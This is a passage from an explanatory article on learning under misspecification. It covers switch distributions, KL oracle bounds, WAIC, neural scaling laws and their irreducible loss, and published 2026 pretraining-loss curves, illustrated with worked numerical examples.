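- one switch at exactly the right moment: about 35 nats
- the switch distribution: at most about 48 nats

This saving of at least 25 nats happens only once. By 100,000 observations it amounts to 0.00025 nats per observation, and both methods are predicting with B. The method carries little risk, though, because with this prior its total loss is at most ln 2 above that of the ordinary Bayesian average, whatever the data.

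The gain also appears when the list of families is infinite. Van Erven and colleagues study histograms on the interval from 0 to 1, where the density is constant within each of k equal bins. If q is smooth, the floor falls as 1/k² while the excess grows with k as (k − 1)/(2n), so the best number of bins grows as n^(1/3). For the density ½ + x, the floor is about 0.046/k². The best number of bins is 6 at 1,000 observations, with a loss about 0.0038 nats above the entropy, and 57 at a million, with a loss about 0.00004 nats above it.

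Each time the best number of bins increases, another round of catching up begins. The switch distribution's average loss exceeds the entropy by an amount of order n^(−2/3), which is the best possible worst-case rate for such densities. Earlier theory suggests that Bayesian averaging is slower by a factor of (ln n)^(2/3). Van Erven and colleagues have not formally proved this, but Bayes did significantly worse than switching in all their simulations.

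AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation estimate the loss of the next prediction and so avoid most of the lag, but they can keep choosing too large a family when a smaller one contains q. Under mild conditions, model selection with the switch distribution finds the right family in that case. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses the switch distribution in neural networks to weight several output layers whose relative performance changes during training.

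### Bounds with the floor in them

An oracle bound compares a learner with the best member of its family, which only someone who knew q could identify. The Bayesian guarantee for a list of candidates, described earlier, is an oracle bound in which the floor is multiplied by exactly 1.

Many bounds for a learner's final prediction are weaker in this respect. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, study learners that predict sequences of H tokens, one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The learner sees n independent sequences and has M candidate rules, none of which need be right, and applies the same rule at every position. With probability at least 1 − δ, the divergence of the learned distribution from q over whole sequences is at most a constant times

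(1 + ε) × floor + ((1 + ε)²/ε) × E, where E = (HG + 1) ln(M/δ)/n.

G is an upper limit on how far any token's log-probability under q can exceed its log-probability under a candidate. The bound holds for any ε > 0 and applies to both maximum likelihood and a Bayesian mixture.

Even if the unspecified constant were 1, the factor on the floor would be above 1. A small ε brings it close to 1 but inflates the other term. With a floor of 0.05 and E = 0.001, the best choice, ε ≈ 0.14, gives a bound of 0.066. With a hundred times as much data the bound is 0.0514, so the gap above the floor shrinks by a factor of only about 11. If the floor were zero, taking ε = 1 would give a bound of 4E, which shrinks as 1/n. Because the constant may exceed 1, the theorem shows that the learner gets within a fixed multiple of the floor, but not that it reaches it.

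Xu and colleagues show that the factor does not grow with H. KL divergence over a sequence is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Squared Hellinger distance has no such exact rule, and earlier work found that with it the factor can grow in proportion to H for computationally efficient methods. Xu and colleagues also prove that the estimation term must grow in proportion to H in the worst case.

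Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, prove KL oracle inequalities for the different problem of choosing among several families that may all be wrong. The target is the family with the lowest floor.

### What a plateau can show

The loss on held-out data estimates the expected loss directly, while Takeuchi's criterion and WAIC estimate it from the training data. All three therefore estimate the sum of the entropy, the floor and the excess loss.

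Watanabe proves that the equation behind WAIC has the same form whether or not the family contains q. This makes WAIC widely applicable, but for the same reason users cannot tell from the estimate which case holds.

As noted earlier, a plateau of 2.419 nats can come with a floor of 0.451, when a learner fits normals of variance 1 to data of variance 3, or with a floor of zero, when the data and the members both have variance e². If the two learners estimate only the mean, with a flat prior, their entire learning curves are the same. After n observations the expected Bayes loss of each is exactly

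2.419 + ½ ln(1 + 1/n) nats.

Measuring the loss more precisely, or at more sample sizes, would not separate them.

The two learners differ in the components of WAIC. The functional variance V averages about 3 for the learner with the wrong variance and about 1 for the other, and an opposite difference in training loss offsets this. In a well-specified regular family, V is close to the number of parameters d. At n = 100, V for the first learner is about 3, give or take 0.4, which is clear evidence that its one-parameter family is misspecified. However, a V close to d does not show that a family is well specified. For Laplace data of variance 1 and the same normal family, V is close to 1 although the floor is 0.072.

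Held-out loss is also noisy. For the first learner, the average loss on 10,000 held-out observations has a standard error of 0.021 nats, about four times the Bayes excess at n = 100. Scoring two predictors on the same observations usually reduces the noise in the difference between their losses, because some of it cancels.

### Separating the floor from the entropy

The floor is easiest to find when the entropy is known, which is possible when the researcher generates the data. Every exact floor given so far comes from such a case.

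For real data, a better model gives a lower limit on a family's floor. No predictor can have an expected loss below the entropy, so family A's floor is at least its plateau minus the loss of any other predictor on the same source. After 2,000 observations, B's loss is 0.006 nats above the entropy, so comparing it with A's plateau gives a lower limit of 0.044 nats for A's floor. The true value is 0.05. A lower limit for B's own floor would require a still better model.

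A check on the closest member's predictions can also give a lower limit without any estimate of the entropy. A normal with variance 1 puts 5 per cent of its probability more than 1.96 from its mean. If the data have variance 3, about 25.8 per cent fall there. The divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions is

0.258 ln(0.258/0.05) + 0.742 ln(0.742/0.95) ≈ 0.24 nats.

Grouping outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence, so the floor is at least 0.24. This bound is just over half of the true value, 0.451. Finer groups would give a tighter bound but need more data to estimate their frequencies.

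Repeated measurements at the same x can sometimes reveal the whole floor. Fushiki's example fits a straight line to the curve x^0.5 with known noise variance 0.01, and the mean squared residual around the best line is 0.03. Two readings at the same x share the same true value, so half their average squared difference estimates the noise variance alone, 0.01. Subtracting this from 0.03 leaves 0.02, the mean squared error of the line. Dividing that by twice the noise variance gives a floor of 1 nat. The calculation relies on the noise being normal, as the family assumes.

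### Neural scaling laws

Researchers who train language models face the same problem with an unknown source. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. A scaling law is a formula fitted to how the loss changes as the network and the collection grow.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as a plain power of the network's size. Taken literally, that formula falls to zero for a large enough network, which is below the entropy of any real text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a constant:

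loss per token = E + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (E is now a constant, not the estimation term above.) Their fitted values were E = 1.69, a = 406.4, α = 0.34, b = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a network with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.083 and 0.163 nats.

These fits describe older models and data, but they show how such formulas relate to the floor. At a fixed model size, more data shrinks only the last term toward zero, so the loss approaches 1.69 + 0.083 and the model-size term behaves like a floor. That term may also include loss that a better training method could remove, since training is not guaranteed to find the member of the family closest to the true density.

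The constant E, often called the irreducible loss, equals the entropy only if networks of unlimited size could represent the source exactly. If every network in the fit reads only the last few thousand tokens, E includes any loss from ignoring earlier text, however large N becomes. The family of independent coins had the same kind of misfit when each toss depended on the one before, which left a floor of 0.368 nats.

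E is also extrapolated, and data over a limited range determine it poorly. The size terms 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 and 1.67 + 187.4/N^0.30 differ by at most 0.006 nats for N from one billion to 100 billion, but their constants differ by 0.02.

The data term does not follow the Bayesian law either. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, d/(2n) is 0.025 nats if each token counts as an independent observation. Replacing d/2 with the learning coefficient cannot raise this value if the prior is positive at the best parameters. The fitted term is 0.163 nats, and it falls as D^(−0.28) instead of 1/D. A trained network is a single set of weights, not a Bayesian posterior, so the Bayesian results do not predict this curve. Xu and colleagues therefore classify pretraining as maximum likelihood and treat the Bayesian mixture as a separate learner.

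### Loss curves published in 2026

The most recent measurements come from developers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models and proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity, which is another name for the average log loss per token, according to Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

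OpenAI puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, covers 13 models, all scored on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

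The held-out text is fixed, so its entropy is the same for every model and cancels in the difference between two losses. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 therefore means that GPT-3.5's loss was at least 0.23 nats per token above that entropy. It is unknown how much of the remaining 0.76 is entropy, so the curve cannot show how far the loss could still fall. The decline must eventually slow, because at 0.156 a year the loss would go from 0.76 to zero in just under five years, and real code is not perfectly predictable.

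A scaling law with fixed constants would have predicted a slowdown already. In the 2022 formula, increasing both N and D tenfold from the 70-billion-parameter network lowers the loss by 0.123 nats, and a second tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.061. For the loss to fall faster, size and data must grow faster, or better methods must change the constants. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had both. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in 2026 it applied two years of accumulated research and caught up on computing power at the same time. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain.

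The horizontal axis of these plots is the date, so they are not learning curves in the sense of loss against n. Each point has its own model family, training data and optimiser. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would at least make the horizontal axis a measure of resources.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also cautions that the held-out text is small and that the losses may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10 per cent fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 11 per cent even when the predictions are equally good. The post notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved through later stages of training. It also expresses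 doubt about the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

Changing the training data causes a subtler problem, because training moves a model towards the member of its family closest to the training source, while held-out loss measures its divergence from the test source. When a learner that has fully learned a 0.6 coin is scored on a 0.8 coin, its loss is 0.092 nats above the 0.8 coin's entropy. Adding tosses of the 0.8 coin to its training data would lower that loss without any change to the family. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on different collections of text by their scores on question-answering benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed dataset. In their small-scale experiments, improvements in public data between 2019 and 2025 reduced the computation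 needed 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for improvements in the models.

Anthropic released its own curve in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pretraining loss has also fallen over time. It notes that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. If two companies score their models on different texts, the gap between their losses includes the difference in the texts' entropy, so it does not show which model is closer to its source.

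### Networks that imitate a Bayesian learner

A network's outputs can approximate Bayesian answers even though its weights are not a posterior. Li and Yang train a network on many simulated datasets, each generated from a parameter drawn from a chosen prior. The trained network takes a new dataset as input and returns an estimate without changing its weights, a form of in-context learning. With squared-error loss, the ideal output is the posterior mean. If the network instead predicts which family generated the data and is trained with log loss, the ideal output is the posterior probability of each family.

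In their experiments, the trained networks had lower squared error than maximum likelihood in logistic regression with small samples, and chose between models better than BIC when data were scarce. Their analysis of parameter estimation assumes that the family contains the true density.

The same method could measure a misspecified learning curve under controlled conditions, because the researcher would know the entropy of the source. The researcher could train a network to forecast the next flip of simulated coins whose head probabilities all lie between 0.7 and 0.9, then test it on a coin with head probability 0.6. If the network had learned the Bayes rule exactly, its loss would level off at the restricted learner's floor, 0.0226 nats above the entropy. If its loss settled below that floor, the network would not have learned the rule exactly.
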